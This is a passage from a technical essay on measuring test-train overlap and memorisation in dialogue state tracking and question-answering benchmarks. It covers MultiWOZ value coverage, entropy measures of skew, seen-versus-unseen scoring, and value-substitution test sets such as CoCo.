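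A count of distinct hotel names comes from *Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking* (2020), which found 37 names in total, 35 of them in the training data. Put side by side, the figures for MultiWOZ look like this:

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mentions of values that occur in training, by slot | Test mentions in that slot | 95.6% to 99.5% |
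| Goel and colleagues | Turns with a value missing from training | All validation turns | 2.48% |
| Nekvinda and Dušek | Slot-value pairs missing from training | No denominator | 0 |
| Nekvinda and Dušek | Triplets missing from training | No denominator | 12 |
| Nekvinda and Dušek | Whole goals also in training or validation data | 1,000 test goals | 17.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Distinct entities in both parts of a small selection | "Total entities" | 78% |
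| *Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism* | Distinct hotel names in training | 37 names in total | 95% |

Later papers that cite such figures can easily misstate what was counted. *Oh My Mistake!* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) says that the slots in MultiWOZ's training and test sets overlap by more than 90%, but Li and colleagues had measured slot values. One would expect the two sets to share all their slots.

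### Measuring skew

A coverage figure doesn't show whether a few values dominate a slot. Qian and colleagues measured this entity bias in the training data with two kinds of entropy, a quantity that is high when many outcomes are about equally likely and low when one outcome dominates. Suppose a slot has R distinct values, and value i makes up a share rᵢ of its occurrences. The normalised Shannon entropy takes every value into account:

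H₁/H₀ = Σ rᵢ log_R(1/rᵢ)

The normalised min-entropy depends only on the most common value:

H∞/H₀ = min over i of log_R(1/rᵢ)

Both equal 1 if all values are equally common and 0 if a single value fills the slot every time.

The train destination has 13 values in Qian and colleagues' count, and "cambridge" has a share of about 0.5. The min-entropy is therefore

log₁₃(1/0.5) = ln 2 / ln 13 = 0.693 / 2.565 ≈ 0.27

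Their table gives 0.269. Their printed formula has "max" where the one above has "min", but this must be a slip. Taking the maximum would pick out the rarest value, whose share can never exceed 1/R, so the result could never fall below 1, yet every figure in their table is below 1.

The Shannon entropy of the same slot is 0.753. If the other 12 destinations shared the remaining half equally, at about 4% each, the entropy would be 0.755. So one value apparently dominates the slot and the rest are almost equally common, which is consistent with a program having generated the tourists' goals.

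The share of the top value is a better measure of how easy a slot is to guess than the normalised entropy. A blind guess is right half the time for a slot with two equally common values, and a blind guess of "cambridge" is right about half the time for its slot. Yet the first slot has a min-entropy of 1, the highest possible, while the second has only 0.27. Dividing by the number of values makes the shapes of distributions easier to compare but hides how easy the guess is, so an auditor should report the top share next to the entropy.

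#### Skew without overlap, and overlap without skew

The day of a restaurant booking has almost no skew, with a Shannon entropy of 0.999 and a min-entropy of 0.955. With seven days, the most common one would have a share of about 16%, compared with 14% in a perfectly even spread. The overlap is still complete, as Goel and colleagues found no restaurant days in the validation data that did not also appear in the training data.

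Training data can also be skewed without sharing any values with the test data. If someone trained a tracker on MultiWOZ and tested it on dialogues about trains in California, the training data would still be heavily skewed towards "cambridge", but the training and test data would have no stations in common.

Skew in training raises a test score only if the same value is also common in the test, as it is in MultiWOZ. Qian and colleagues warn that memorisation may go unnoticed for this reason. Skew also affects coverage figures, since a few very common values can bring mention coverage close to 100% even when most distinct values are new, as in the example with Ely and Norwich. An auditor therefore needs to measure both.

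### What exact matching misses

#### Partial names

In *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) added a category for partly familiar names. Named-entity recognition is the task of finding names in text and sorting them into types such as person or place. A test mention is an exact match if the training data contains the same string with the same type. It is a partial match if at least one of its words, excluding very common ones like "the", occurs in a training name of the same type. All other mentions are new.

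In CoNLL03, a standard set of news articles, 52% of the test mentions were exact matches, 20% were partial and 28% were new. The types differed widely:

| Type of name in CoNLL03 | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Organisation | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Person | 14% | 43% | 43% |

Exact matching would make 86% of the people's names look new, but half of those contain a word that appears in the training data, probably often a common first name or surname. Even in WNUT17, a set of social media posts designed to have no exact overlap, 12% of test mentions were partial matches.

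Matching names that share one word would be too loose a rule for MultiWOZ, because many of its names contain "hotel", "house", "lodge" or "cambridge". It would match "aylesbray lodge" with "cambridge lodge", when the useful match is the correctly spelt name of the same guesthouse. Ignoring words that occur in many names, or counting the letters that differ, would work better.

#### Paraphrase

Two users can ask for the same thing in different words. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) offers a way to look for near-copies of whole items. It compares each test item with every training item, keeps the highest similarity, and averages the results over the n test items:

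overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(testᵢ, trainⱼ)

The amount of overlap found depends on how one measures similarity. The request "i need a train to ely on friday" and its paraphrase "friday, i want to get to ely by train" use 11 different words between them and share five, a similarity of 45%. The request "i need a train to norwich on monday" shares six of ten words with the original, or 60%, although the town and the day are both different. A measure based on words alone would therefore rate the different request as more similar to the original than the paraphrase is. For dialogue state tracking, comparing the wording and the dialogue states separately would help.

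An average similarity of 60% could also mean either that every test item loosely resembles a training item or that more than half the test items are exact copies. An auditor can tell these cases apart by looking at the full range of best-match scores and reading the highest-scoring pairs. Matching against web-scale text is harder because that text may contain copies in many formats.

#### Combinations of slots

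A test whose values all appear in training may combine them in new ways or repeat combinations from training. *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (2021) distinguishes these cases for programs that extract facts from text, such as which company employs a person. A test fact is an exact match if training contains the same two names in the same relation. It is a partial match if only one of the names appears in training, in the same position and in a relation of the same type, and it is new otherwise.

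The same idea applies to MultiWOZ. An auditor could check whether "portuguese" food and the centre of town ever occur together in a training state, as well as whether each occurs separately. For larger combinations, the generous matching rule that Zhang and colleagues used would also work if the auditor reports the results by the number of triplets.

The slots can also form patterns of their own, whatever their values. Li and colleagues took the user turns that give the number of people for a restaurant booking and counted which other restaurant slots the user filled in the same turn:

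| Slot filled in the same turn as the number of people | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Booking time | 39.2% | 37.7% |
| Booking day | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| Name | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Food | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Area | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Price range | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The two columns are nearly the same, and moving about 4% of the test cases to different rows would make them match. The cases are also unevenly spread, with the day and the time making up about three quarters of them. Li and colleagues calculate an entropy of 0.57 for the test column, compared with 0.78 for an even spread.

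Users in MultiWOZ rarely ask for a Chinese restaurant for eight people in one sentence, though a user easily could. They usually choose the restaurant first and then give the booking details together, much as their instructions were laid out. A tracker can learn that the party size appears with a day and a time, and this is almost always true in the test set too. Replacing every name in the test set with a new one would not change this pattern.

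## Scoring seen and unseen test items separately

Counting shared values shows where a model could have answered from memory, but not how much memory added to its score. The cheapest way to estimate that is to leave the test set as it is, label each item by what it shares with the training data, and compute a score for each group. Nobody has to write new items or retrain a model. If group k makes up a share wₖ of the test set and the model's accuracy on it is aₖ, then

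total score = Σ wₖaₖ

With two groups, seen and unseen, rearranging this gives an estimate of the inflation:

total score − a_unseen = w_seen × (a_seen − a_unseen)

Overlap inflates a score substantially only if the seen group is large and the model does much better on it than on the unseen group. This estimate of the inflation assumes that, without the overlap, the model would have done no better on the seen items than on the unseen ones, which may well be false.

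### Repeated questions and repeated answers

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, applied this method to three sets of factual questions. Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from search engines, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites. All three are split randomly and contain no exact duplicate questions.

In Natural Questions, 63.6% of test questions had the same answer as at least one training question, compared with 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions. A program matched the answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.

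Repeated questions are harder to find automatically because the wording varies. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found repeats for 32.5% of the sample from Natural Questions, 33.6% from TriviaQA and 27.5% from WebQuestions. When two annotators labelled the same 100 questions, they agreed on 93%. In a check of 100 repeated pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. In one pair, both questions ask who played Pink in *The Wall*, but only the test question mentions the band, Pink Floyd.

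A repeated question always has a repeated answer, so the Natural Questions test set divides into three groups. About 32.5% of the items repeat a training question, 31.1% share only an answer with the training set (63.6 − 32.5), and 36.4% share neither.

### Where the points come from

The table applies the identity to three systems on Natural Questions. BART and the much larger T5-11B answer without retrieving any text. Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves 100 passages from Wikipedia and writes its answer from them. Each cell gives the system's accuracy on a group and the points that group adds to the total.

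| System | Repeated question | Shared answer only | Neither | Sum | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 67.6%, adds 22.0 | 10.2%, adds 3.2 | 0.8%, adds 0.3 | 25.4 | 26.5 |
| T5-11B | 77.2%, adds 25.1 | 22.2%, adds 6.9 | 9.4%, adds 3.4 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 71.3%, adds 23.2 | 48.3%, adds 15.0 | 34.5%, adds 12.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |

The sums use unrounded figures. BART gets about 86% of its points from repeated questions, T5-11B gets 71% and Fusion-in-Decoder gets 46%. BART and Fusion-in-Decoder are less than four points apart on repeated questions, so nearly all of the 25-point difference in their totals comes from the other two groups. T5-11B scores highest of the three on repeated questions, although its total is 15 points below Fusion-in-Decoder's.

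These shares are not the same as inflation, because Fusion-in-Decoder could have found many of the repeated answers in Wikipedia without having trained on the questions. If every question that isn't a repeat counts as unseen, Fusion-in-Decoder's accuracy on unseen questions is 40.9% and BART's is 5.1%, which puts the inflation at about 10 points for Fusion-in-Decoder and 20 for BART. If a question counts as unseen only when neither it nor its answer appears in the training set, the estimates rise to about 16 and 25 points.

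Which estimate to use depends on what the score is meant to measure. A test can reasonably include answers that also appear in the training data, because people will keep asking new questions whose answer is "India". Including near-copies of training questions is much harder to justify.

The sums are 0.6 to 1.2 points below the reported totals, mainly because the group shares are partly estimates. Only the 63.6% comes from the whole test set. The 32.5% share of repeated questions comes from a sample of 1,000, so it has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and raising it to 34.4% would close BART's gap. The accuracy on repeated questions also has sampling error because it is based on only about 325 questions. All three sums are too low, so the sample probably contained slightly fewer repeats, or slightly harder questions, than the full test set.

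The other systems and datasets show the same pattern. Averaged over all of them, accuracy was 63 points higher on repeated than on non-repeated data, or 61 points higher in the version Lewis and colleagues published in 2021.

Overlap can also be a matter of degree. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tests four programs that predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. It groups 2,600 test structures by similarity to the training data and plots each group's success rate with a 95% confidence interval. Accuracy clearly rises with similarity. For MultiWOZ, a similar grading could place a misspelt hotel name between one seen in training and a new one.

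### A baseline that only looks up answers

Lewis and colleagues also built a system that finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that training question's answer, so it can never give an answer that isn't in the training data. One version measures similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and needs no training. The "dense" version compares numerical representations of the questions from a trained retrieval model.

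| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, shared words | 22.2% | 23.5% | 19.4% |
| Nearest neighbour, dense | 26.7% | 28.9% | 26.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 26.7% | 27.4% |

The dense version matches BART, scoring about 27% with no ability to produce a new answer, so a score of 27% on this test is no evidence of that ability. The matching totals don't prove that BART works by lookup, because two systems can reach the same total by getting different questions right. But the group scores make lookup more likely. On Natural Questions, the dense baseline correctly answers 69.4% of the repeated questions, 7.0% of those that share only an answer with the training set, and necessarily none of the rest, which is close to BART's scores on the same groups.

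A low score from a weak baseline doesn't rule out leakage. The shared-words version scores 4.5 points lower than the dense version on the same questions, so its score understates what a system could get from the training data. An auditor should try several similarity measures and report the highest score.

*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of baseline to reveal leakage in drug design, for models that predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. The baseline finds the five training examples most similar to the test case and averages their measured binding strengths. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the true values, competitive with some published deep-learning models. Matching on the small molecule alone still gave 0.707. About 49% of the test cases had a very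 close match in the training data.

When Graber and colleagues removed the close matches from the training data, the main baseline's correlation fell to 0.653. That is still fairly high, presumably because similar molecules tend to bind with similar strength even when they aren't near-copies. A strong nearest-neighbour score can therefore partly reflect a real regularity that a good model should use. This is less of a concern in question answering, where two merely similar questions seldom have the same answer.

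### Wrong answers from the training set

Accuracy by group doesn't show what a model outputs when it is wrong. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, found that BART gave answers from the training set far too often on WebQuestions. These made up 88.5% of all its outputs, but only 59.3% of the correct answers to the test questions.

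Of the model's 609 correct outputs, 604 were training answers, and the other five combined words from training answers and the question. Of its 1,417 wrong outputs, 1,189 were training answers. The wrong outputs are stronger evidence that the model was repeating training answers, because a correct answer that occurs in training could have come from real knowledge.

Wang and colleagues then tested BART on questions from SQuAD, where only 1.0% of the sampled test questions repeat a training question and 24.0% of test answers occur in training. BART scored 1.5%, compared with 30.0% on their version of WebQuestions. The drop is too large for overlap alone to explain. SQuAD's questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, and some may be very hard for any system without it.

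Larger models depend less on answers from the training set. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) found that on Natural Questions, 53.3% of T5-11B's outputs for questions about new entities were answers from the training set.

In *Padārtha (2026)*, a benchmark for finding and classifying names in classical Sanskrit, every model finds more of the names that occur in the training data than of those that don't, and fine-tuned models have some of the largest gaps. Google's Gemini still finds 55.6% to 67.2% of the unseen names. But "unseen" means only that a name is missing from the benchmark's own training set, and Gemini's pre-training text may have included some of these names.

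*Padārtha* also scores a group of 1,227 test mentions in which a name has a different type from its usual one, so recalling the usual type gives the wrong answer. The fine-tuned models gave the wrong label to 27.4% to 32.6% of these mentions, at least as often as they gave the right one. Such a group is useful because an auditor can build it even if every name in the test set is familiar.

### Are unseen items simply harder?

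When data is split at random, a common answer is more likely than a rare one to appear in both the training and test sets. The unseen group therefore has a larger share of rare answers, and a model might do worse on those for reasons unrelated to the split. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect countries, whole numbers and public figures to be less common as answers to the questions with no overlap.

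Language models do answer questions about rare facts less accurately. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the pre-training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, the 2022 language model BLOOM-176B was 25% accurate on questions with about ten such documents and above 55% accurate on those with about 10,000.

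To test whether the documents made the difference, they trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Performance fell most on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. BART may therefore fail on an unseen answer partly because its pre-training data contained little about the subject, and not because its fine-tuning data lacked a matching question.

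People showed the opposite trend and were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rare questions are inherently harder, because the people could read the relevant Wikipedia text and the models could not.

Matching on frequency would separate the two effects. The auditor sorts the items into bands by how common their answers are, compares seen with unseen items inside each band, and averages the differences with the same weights for both groups. The frequencies have to come from an outside source such as Wikipedia, because an unseen answer has a training count of zero by definition. Suppose a test has 100 seen and 100 unseen items:

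| Answers | Accuracy on seen items | Accuracy on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% (80 items) | 60% (20 items) |
| Rare | 40% (20 items) | 30% (80 items) |
| All | 64% | 36% |

The raw gap between seen and unseen items is 28 points, but within each frequency band it is 10. The other 18 points arise because most of the unseen items are rare.

Liu and colleagues made a partial check of this kind on Natural Questions, covering the frequency of question patterns but not of answers. They reduced each question to a pattern, such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]", and counted how often it occurred in training. Fusion-in-Decoder did better on common patterns. But the repeated and new questions had similar mixes of common and rare patterns, so pattern frequency cannot explain the gap in scores between them.

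Liu and colleagues also found that, among questions that combined familiar parts in new ways, accuracy was lower when the question named something very common. For example, when asked how many farmers there are in the USA, the model gave the number of farms, which it had found in an article on the same subject. New names caused fewer errors than one might expect. In 100 questions, they replaced a new name with a familiar one, in both the question and the retrieved passages, and 73% of the answers stayed the same.

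For BART, rarity is unlikely to be the main explanation. It answers 67.6% of repeated questions correctly but 10.2% of questions that share only their answer with the training data, even though the answers to both kinds appear in training. Repeated questions may concern more popular subjects, but that would have to explain a gap of 57 points.

Matching fails when the groups have no comparable members. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, had this problem when they grouped language models by whether a benchmark came out before the model's training data ended. In a set of 12 models, for 9 of 11 benchmarks, no model was certain to be clean (not exposed to the benchmark in training). In a larger set of 69, the only clean models were a few old, weak ones, and the estimated effect on one benchmark changed sign with the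 method of averaging. They found a stable effect only when they chose a benchmark where the two groups overlapped in ability.

### Why the method fails on MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ also has few unseen items to score, as Li and colleagues found nearly all of its test values in the training data. A score on so few items is mostly noise. Nekvinda and Dušek found 12 new triplets. If a tracker were scored once on each and got six right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 21% to 79%.

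The few unseen values are also a poor test of how a tracker handles new values, because many are misspellings or times of day. In the TripPy paper, Heck and colleagues plotted how often the tracker found a value against the number of times it had occurred in training. The tracker did much better once a value had about 50 training examples, but it found unseen values about as often as rare ones. They think this is probably because times of day are easy to spot, so other unseen values may be harder to find. In 2022, Heck and colleagues reported that the same tracker's joint goal accuracy was 55.3% on the original test set and 40.1% on one with mostly invented values.

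Joint goal accuracy further complicates the comparison because it scores the whole dialogue state at each turn. Suppose 2% of triplets are new and a tracker has a 95% chance of getting any triplet right, whether or not it is new. A state with one triplet has a 2% chance of containing a new one, and the tracker gets 95% of such states right. With six triplets, those figures become 11% and 74%. Turns with new values would therefore tend to have more triplets and score lower on average, even though novelty had no effect. Scoring each slot separately avoids this problem but does not add the missing hotels and stations.

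## Replacing the values in an existing test set

An auditor can add the missing hotels and stations to the test set through value substitution, which replaces slot values in the conversations and their labels. This takes much less work than collecting new conversations and leaves the training data unchanged. The auditor then runs the same tracker on the old and new versions of the test set and compares the scores.

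### The procedure

Qian and colleagues illustrate their modified test set with a conversation in which "best western of long beach" replaces "bridge guest house". The following conversation is made up, based on that swap. A user asks for bridge guest house by name, and the clerk describes it as a moderately priced guesthouse in the south. The user books it for two people for three nights from Friday, then asks for a taxi from "the bridge" to a restaurant.

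#### Choosing the slots

The best slots to change are the names of hotels, restaurants and attractions, and train and taxi departure points and destinations, because users of a real service will keep mentioning new ones. Days, areas and price ranges can stay the same. In the example, the hotel name changes, and the taxi's departure point changes with it because the taxi leaves from the hotel.

Times need more care because they depend on one another. Soltau and colleagues rebuilt the validation and test sets of MultiWOZ for a contest on spoken conversations. According to *OLISIA* (2023), which describes a tracker for such conversations, the organisers replaced hotel names, restaurant names, and train departures and destinations, and shifted all the times by a constant amount. In the Birmingham conversation from earlier, a shift of seven minutes would move the user's deadline from 16:15 to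 16:22 and the train's arrival from 15:44 to 15:51, so the train would still arrive before the deadline. If the times were replaced at random, the user could end up booking a train that arrives too late.

This kind of replacement leaves most of the dialogue state unchanged. *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn* (2023) reports that open slots make up about 30% of all slots and time slots about 10%.

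#### Choosing and checking the new values

Each new value should be the same kind of thing as the old one. For each MultiWOZ slot, Qian and colleagues looked for a similar slot in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, another public collection of labelled conversations, and used that slot's values.

The auditor then searches the training data for every candidate. The search should cover all slots, not only the matching one, and the users' and clerks' words as well as the labels. It should also cover parts of names. Another of Qian and colleagues' new names is "hotel kings cross", and London Kings Cross is one of the stations in MultiWOZ. If the auditor searched only for the full name, the hotel would pass as new even though "kings cross" is familiar.

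#### Replacing every mention

In the example, the name has to change in six places:

| Where the name occurs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's request for a hotel | "bridge guest house" | "best western of long beach" |
| Clerk's description | "bridge guest house" | "best western of long beach" |
| Hotel name in the label, at this and every later turn | bridge guest house | best western of long beach |
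| User's request for a taxi | "the bridge" | "the best western" |
| Taxi departure in the label | bridge guest house | best western of long beach |
| Database entry | bridge guest house | best western of long beach |

If the label keeps the old name, a tracker that reads the conversation correctly is marked wrong at every turn from then on. This may have happened in one of the conversations that Qian and colleagues print. The user asks about "cinelux almaden cinema", and the label contains that name, but it also contains "saint johns college", which nobody mentions, so no tracker that relies on the conversation could match the label exactly. The original label may have held two forms of the college's name, and the program may have replaced only one.

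Plain search-and-replace also makes the mistake of changing text that should stay the same. A program that changes "cambridge" wherever it occurs will change the middle of "the cambridge arts theatre". Replacing longer names first avoids this. MultiWOZ 2.2 records the positions of open values in the text, so a program can edit those positions instead of searching for strings.

The new name may also conflict with unchanged details. In the example, the clerk now describes a Best Western as a guesthouse, and the label for the hotel's type is still "guesthouse". A tracker that infers the type from the name will output "hotel" and fail the turn, even though it got the name right. Replacing guesthouse names only with other guesthouse names would prevent this.

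#### Aliases and partial mentions

A search for the full name would miss the user's phrase "the bridge". The conversation would then have a taxi leaving from the old place, while its label names a hotel in Long Beach. An auditor therefore needs a list of short forms for each old name and a matching short form for each new one. The auditor also has to decide whether to reproduce misspellings. If the user originally typed "brige guest house" and the replacement is spelt correctly, the new conversation is slightly easier than the old one.

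Some mentions share no words with the label, such as "upscale" for the price range "expensive". Heck and colleagues trained a helper model to find where each labelled value occurs in a turn, including when it is reworded. On MultiWOZ 2.1, the model marked the right words for a single slot in 99.8% of turns on average, and for all slots at once in 94.4%. They built it to prepare training data, but it would also suit finding the values to replace in a test set. Someone should still read a sample of the edited conversations, because the model got at least one slot wrong in 5.6% of turns.

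#### Keeping the database in step

A tracker that only reads the conversation doesn't need the database, but a system that looks up hotels needs one with the new names, because a search for a Best Western in the old database finds nothing. The simplest fix is to rename the existing entry and keep its area, price and phone number, so that everything the clerk says about the hotel remains true. The train timetable also needs any new stations.

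A tracker that works by classification can only output values on its lists, so the auditor has to add the new names to them. The test then measures how the tracker handles values that are on its lists but did not appear in training.

The auditor must also decide whether to replace a name such as "bridge guest house" with the same new name in every conversation. Using one fixed replacement per name keeps a single database valid for the whole test set, and Heck and colleagues used fixed replacements in a test set of their own. However, the score then depends heavily on a few replacements. If "cambridge" always becomes "fresno", the results for about half of the train destinations depend on how well the tracker handles "fresno". Drawing several sets of replacements and averaging the scores would reduce this risk.

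### Sources of new values

#### The same dataset

Li and colleagues tried two lists of new values. The first consists mainly of the unseen test values they had counted. These suit the conversations but include many misspellings and times of day.

Where a slot had no such values, the list contains familiar ones. Its train destinations include "cambridge". For the number of people in a hotel booking, it has 11, 22, 33 and so on up to 88, which look invented. A score based on this list therefore combines results on new names, typing errors, familiar stations and very large group sizes.

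In *Counterfactual Matters*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) drew replacements from MultiWOZ's list of permitted values for each slot. Most of these presumably occur in the training data. Their method mainly changes how often each value appears and which values appear together. "Cambridge" fell from 46.8% of train departures in the test set to 3.7%, about what an even draw from 27 values would give.

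#### Another dataset

The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset offers many real names, some of them long and awkward, like "best western of long beach", but matching its slots to MultiWOZ's is difficult. Heck and colleagues examined the test set with replaced values and found that street names could become hotel names and restaurants could become train stops. They also found that only names, departures and destinations had changed, and that the same original name could get different replacements in different conversations. Qian and colleagues, however, describe the set as having all entities replaced.

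#### Wikipedia and other outside sources

The second list from Li and colleagues uses values from outside MultiWOZ, such as hotel names from Wikipedia. It has six hotels, including "grand hyatt" and "jade bay resort", and six restaurants, including "nikka ramen". It also has sixteen railway stations, including Oxnard and Fullerton in California, with eight for departures and eight for destinations.

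An outside source can supply as many names as needed, but well-known names are not new to every tracker. SimpleTOD starts from GPT-2, whose pre-training text very probably included "grand hyatt" and "statue of liberty". Such names count as unseen values, but the model may still track them more easily than the name of a guesthouse that has never had a web page.

Besides changing names, this list makes hotel and train bookings start on dates from "april 11th" to "april 20th" instead of on a day of the week. Parties have 30 to 39 people, and hotel stays last 30 to 39 nights. Training on MultiWOZ gives a tracker little basis for treating "april 14th" as a day, so failing to do so doesn't show whether it memorised hotels.

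#### Invented names

Heck and colleagues replaced most values in their own test set with fictional but meaningful ones, and 84% of the resulting values were missing from MultiWOZ's original lists. A model can't have learned about a fictional hotel during pre-training. But the names need to be realistic, because a hotel name that doesn't look like one tests something else, and scrambled names are an extreme case of this. For trackers built on pre-trained models, the best choices are probably obscure real places of the right kind or convincing invented ones.

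### A fall of 29 points on one tracker

Qian and colleagues ran a tracker based on BART on the original test set and on their version with replaced values. Its joint goal accuracy fell from 56.0±0.7 to 27.0±2.0. In a conversation that it had handled correctly with the original values, it produced names that did not occur in the text.

The "29% drop" in the paper's abstract is a drop of 29 percentage points. The tracker lost about 52% of its original score (29.0/56.0). A reader who took 29% as a relative loss would expect the tracker to score about 40% on the new set.

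There is also some doubt about the starting score. The table with the result gives 56.0±0.7 as the score on MultiWOZ 2.1, but the paper's main results list that score for version 2.2 and 57.9±0.5 for 2.1. If the comparison was with 2.1, the score fell by about 31 points. Either way, the fall is far larger than the variation shown by the ± figures.

A bigger limitation is that they report this comparison for only one tracker. They also trained TRADE and SimpleTOD, but give no scores for them on the test set with replaced values. Heck and colleagues later ran two copying trackers on that set. TripPy's score fell from 55.3% on the original MultiWOZ 2.1 test set to 29.2%, and the score of an improved version, TripPy-R, fell from 56.0% to 29.7%. In total, three trackers of two designs lost between 26 and 29 points.

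The similarity is a little surprising, since Cho and colleagues found trackers that copy values more robust to unseen names than trackers that generate them. The mixed-up name types may explain it, because TripPy-R often failed to identify an unlikely station name as a value to copy. Hiding the values in the clerk's lines, so that the tracker had to rely on the surrounding words, raised its score from 29.7% to 36.0%.

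TripPy scored 40.1% on the set with invented names. Its score fell by 26 points with one set of new values and by 15 with another. The difference between these drops shows how much the choice of replacements matters, and neither drop measures the inflation in TripPy's original score.

### CoCo: changing only the last thing the user said

Li and colleagues used a more cautious rule. At each turn, they looked only at the values that the user had just added to the state. They replaced a value if it occurred in the user's latest line but not in the clerk's line before it, and they left earlier turns unchanged.

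They give a reason for each restriction. If the clerk has recommended a British restaurant and the user accepts, changing the food in the user's reply would make the conversation incoherent. If the value never occurs in the text, as with "yes" for hotel parking, changing the label would make it wrong, because the dialogue wouldn't change with it. A value that only the user has mentioned causes neither problem.

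In one example, the user has already chosen the centre of town and now asks for British food at 18:00. The program can replace "british" and "18:00", perhaps with "lobster" and "21:07" from the outside list. It doesn't change the area, because the area came up in an earlier turn.

When slot values in the MultiWOZ 2.1 test set were replaced with others from the same dataset, the joint goal accuracy of TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy fell by up to 11.8 points. With values from outside the dataset, it fell by about 10 more points, and by similar amounts for all three trackers. This second drop is harder to interpret because the outside list introduced calendar dates and parties of 35 as well as new names.

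#### Generated conversations

Value substitution keeps the same slots in each line, so it can't produce an unusual request such as a Chinese restaurant for eight people. To get such requests, Li and colleagues built CoCo, short for "controllable counterfactuals", which writes a new line for the user in four steps:

1. Take the slots and values that the user gave in the latest turn. Drop some slots, add others, and replace values.
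2. Give the new set of slots and values, together with the clerk's previous line, to a small language model trained to write the user's reply.
3. Throw out any reply that lacks a required value.
4. Throw out any reply in which a trained classifier detects a slot that shouldn't be there.

The classifier is there because the language model has learned MultiWOZ's usual slot combinations, so it tends to add an unrequested booking time when the user gives a party size.

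The user can choose slot combinations that are frequent, neutral or rare in the training data. If no generated reply passes the checks, a version called CoCo+ simply substitutes values. With rare combinations and outside values, CoCo+ lowered TRADE's score from 49.4% to 18.6%, and that of TripPy, the most robust of the three models, from 61.3% to 35.5%.

TRADE's new score, 18.6, is close to the lowest it could get. CoCo doesn't alter turns at which the user adds nothing to the state, and TRADE's correct answers on these unaltered turns contribute 13.8 points. The altered turns contributed 35.6 points before the change (49.4 − 13.8) and 4.8 after it, so TRADE lost about 87% of its correct answers on them.

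New values account for only part of these falls. Li and colleagues switched off one operation at a time in a full version of CoCo and scored the trackers again:

| Version of CoCo | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 26.2% | 31.6% | 42.3% |
| Without replacing values | 34.1% | 40.9% | 48.3% |
| Without adding slots | 30.4% | 36.0% | 50.4% |
| Without dropping slots | 25.7% | 31.1% | 42.1% |

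For TRADE and SimpleTOD, replacing values did the most damage. TripPy suffered more from the added slots. Even without any replacement of existing values, all three scored well below their results on the original test set. (The added slots bring their own values from the same outside list, so this row is not entirely free of new values either.)

Faulty generated lines don't seem to be the cause. Three people judged 100 turns of each type. By majority vote, the user's line matched its label in 96% to 99% of turns with changed slots, compared with 85% of the original turns. The lines with rare combinations seemed human in 82% of cases and the originals in 87%, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 turns each. Translating the original lines into German and back, which reworded them without changing values or slots, lowered the trackers' scores by at most two points.

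Li and colleagues also added CoCo+ conversations to the training data, using a separate list of outside values. TripPy's score on the hardest test rose from 35.5% to 56.2%. The hotels and stations added to the training data differed from those in the test, so TripPy can't have memorised the answers. But the training list had dates such as "march 11th" and parties of 20 to 29, so some of the gain probably comes from learning those formats. TripPy's score on the original test set also rose slightly, from 61.3% to 62.6%.

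### Why the falls are hard to compare

The main results are these:

| Source of the result | New values | Other changes | Tracker | Original | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Another dataset | None intended | BART | 56.0% | 27.0% |
| Heck and colleagues | The same replaced test set | None intended | TripPy | 55.3% | 29.2% |
| Heck and colleagues | Mostly invented | None intended | TripPy | 55.3% | 40.1% |
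| Li and colleagues | Outside list | Rare slot combinations | TRADE | 49.4% | 18.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Outside list | Rare slot combinations | TripPy | 61.3% | 35.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | MultiWOZ's own list | Different frequencies | TRADE | 49.1% | 15.5% |

The 29-point fall in the first row is larger than the 11.8 points that Li and colleagues found with plain value substitution, but this doesn't show that BART memorises more than the other trackers, because the two tests change very different amounts of each conversation. In the bridge guest house example, Li and colleagues would replace the hotel's name when testing the first turn, where the user gives it. When testing the second turn, they would change only the booking details, and the hotel would be bridge guest house again. If the clerk had suggested the hotel, they would not change its name at all. In a test set like Qian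 and colleagues', the new name stays in the state until the end of the conversation.

Joint goal accuracy magnifies this difference. Suppose a tracker gets each familiar value right 95% of the time and each new one 80% of the time, with independent errors. For a state with six values, its accuracy is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74% with no new values

0.95⁵ × 0.80 ≈ 62% with one new value

0.95³ × 0.80³ ≈ 44% with three new values

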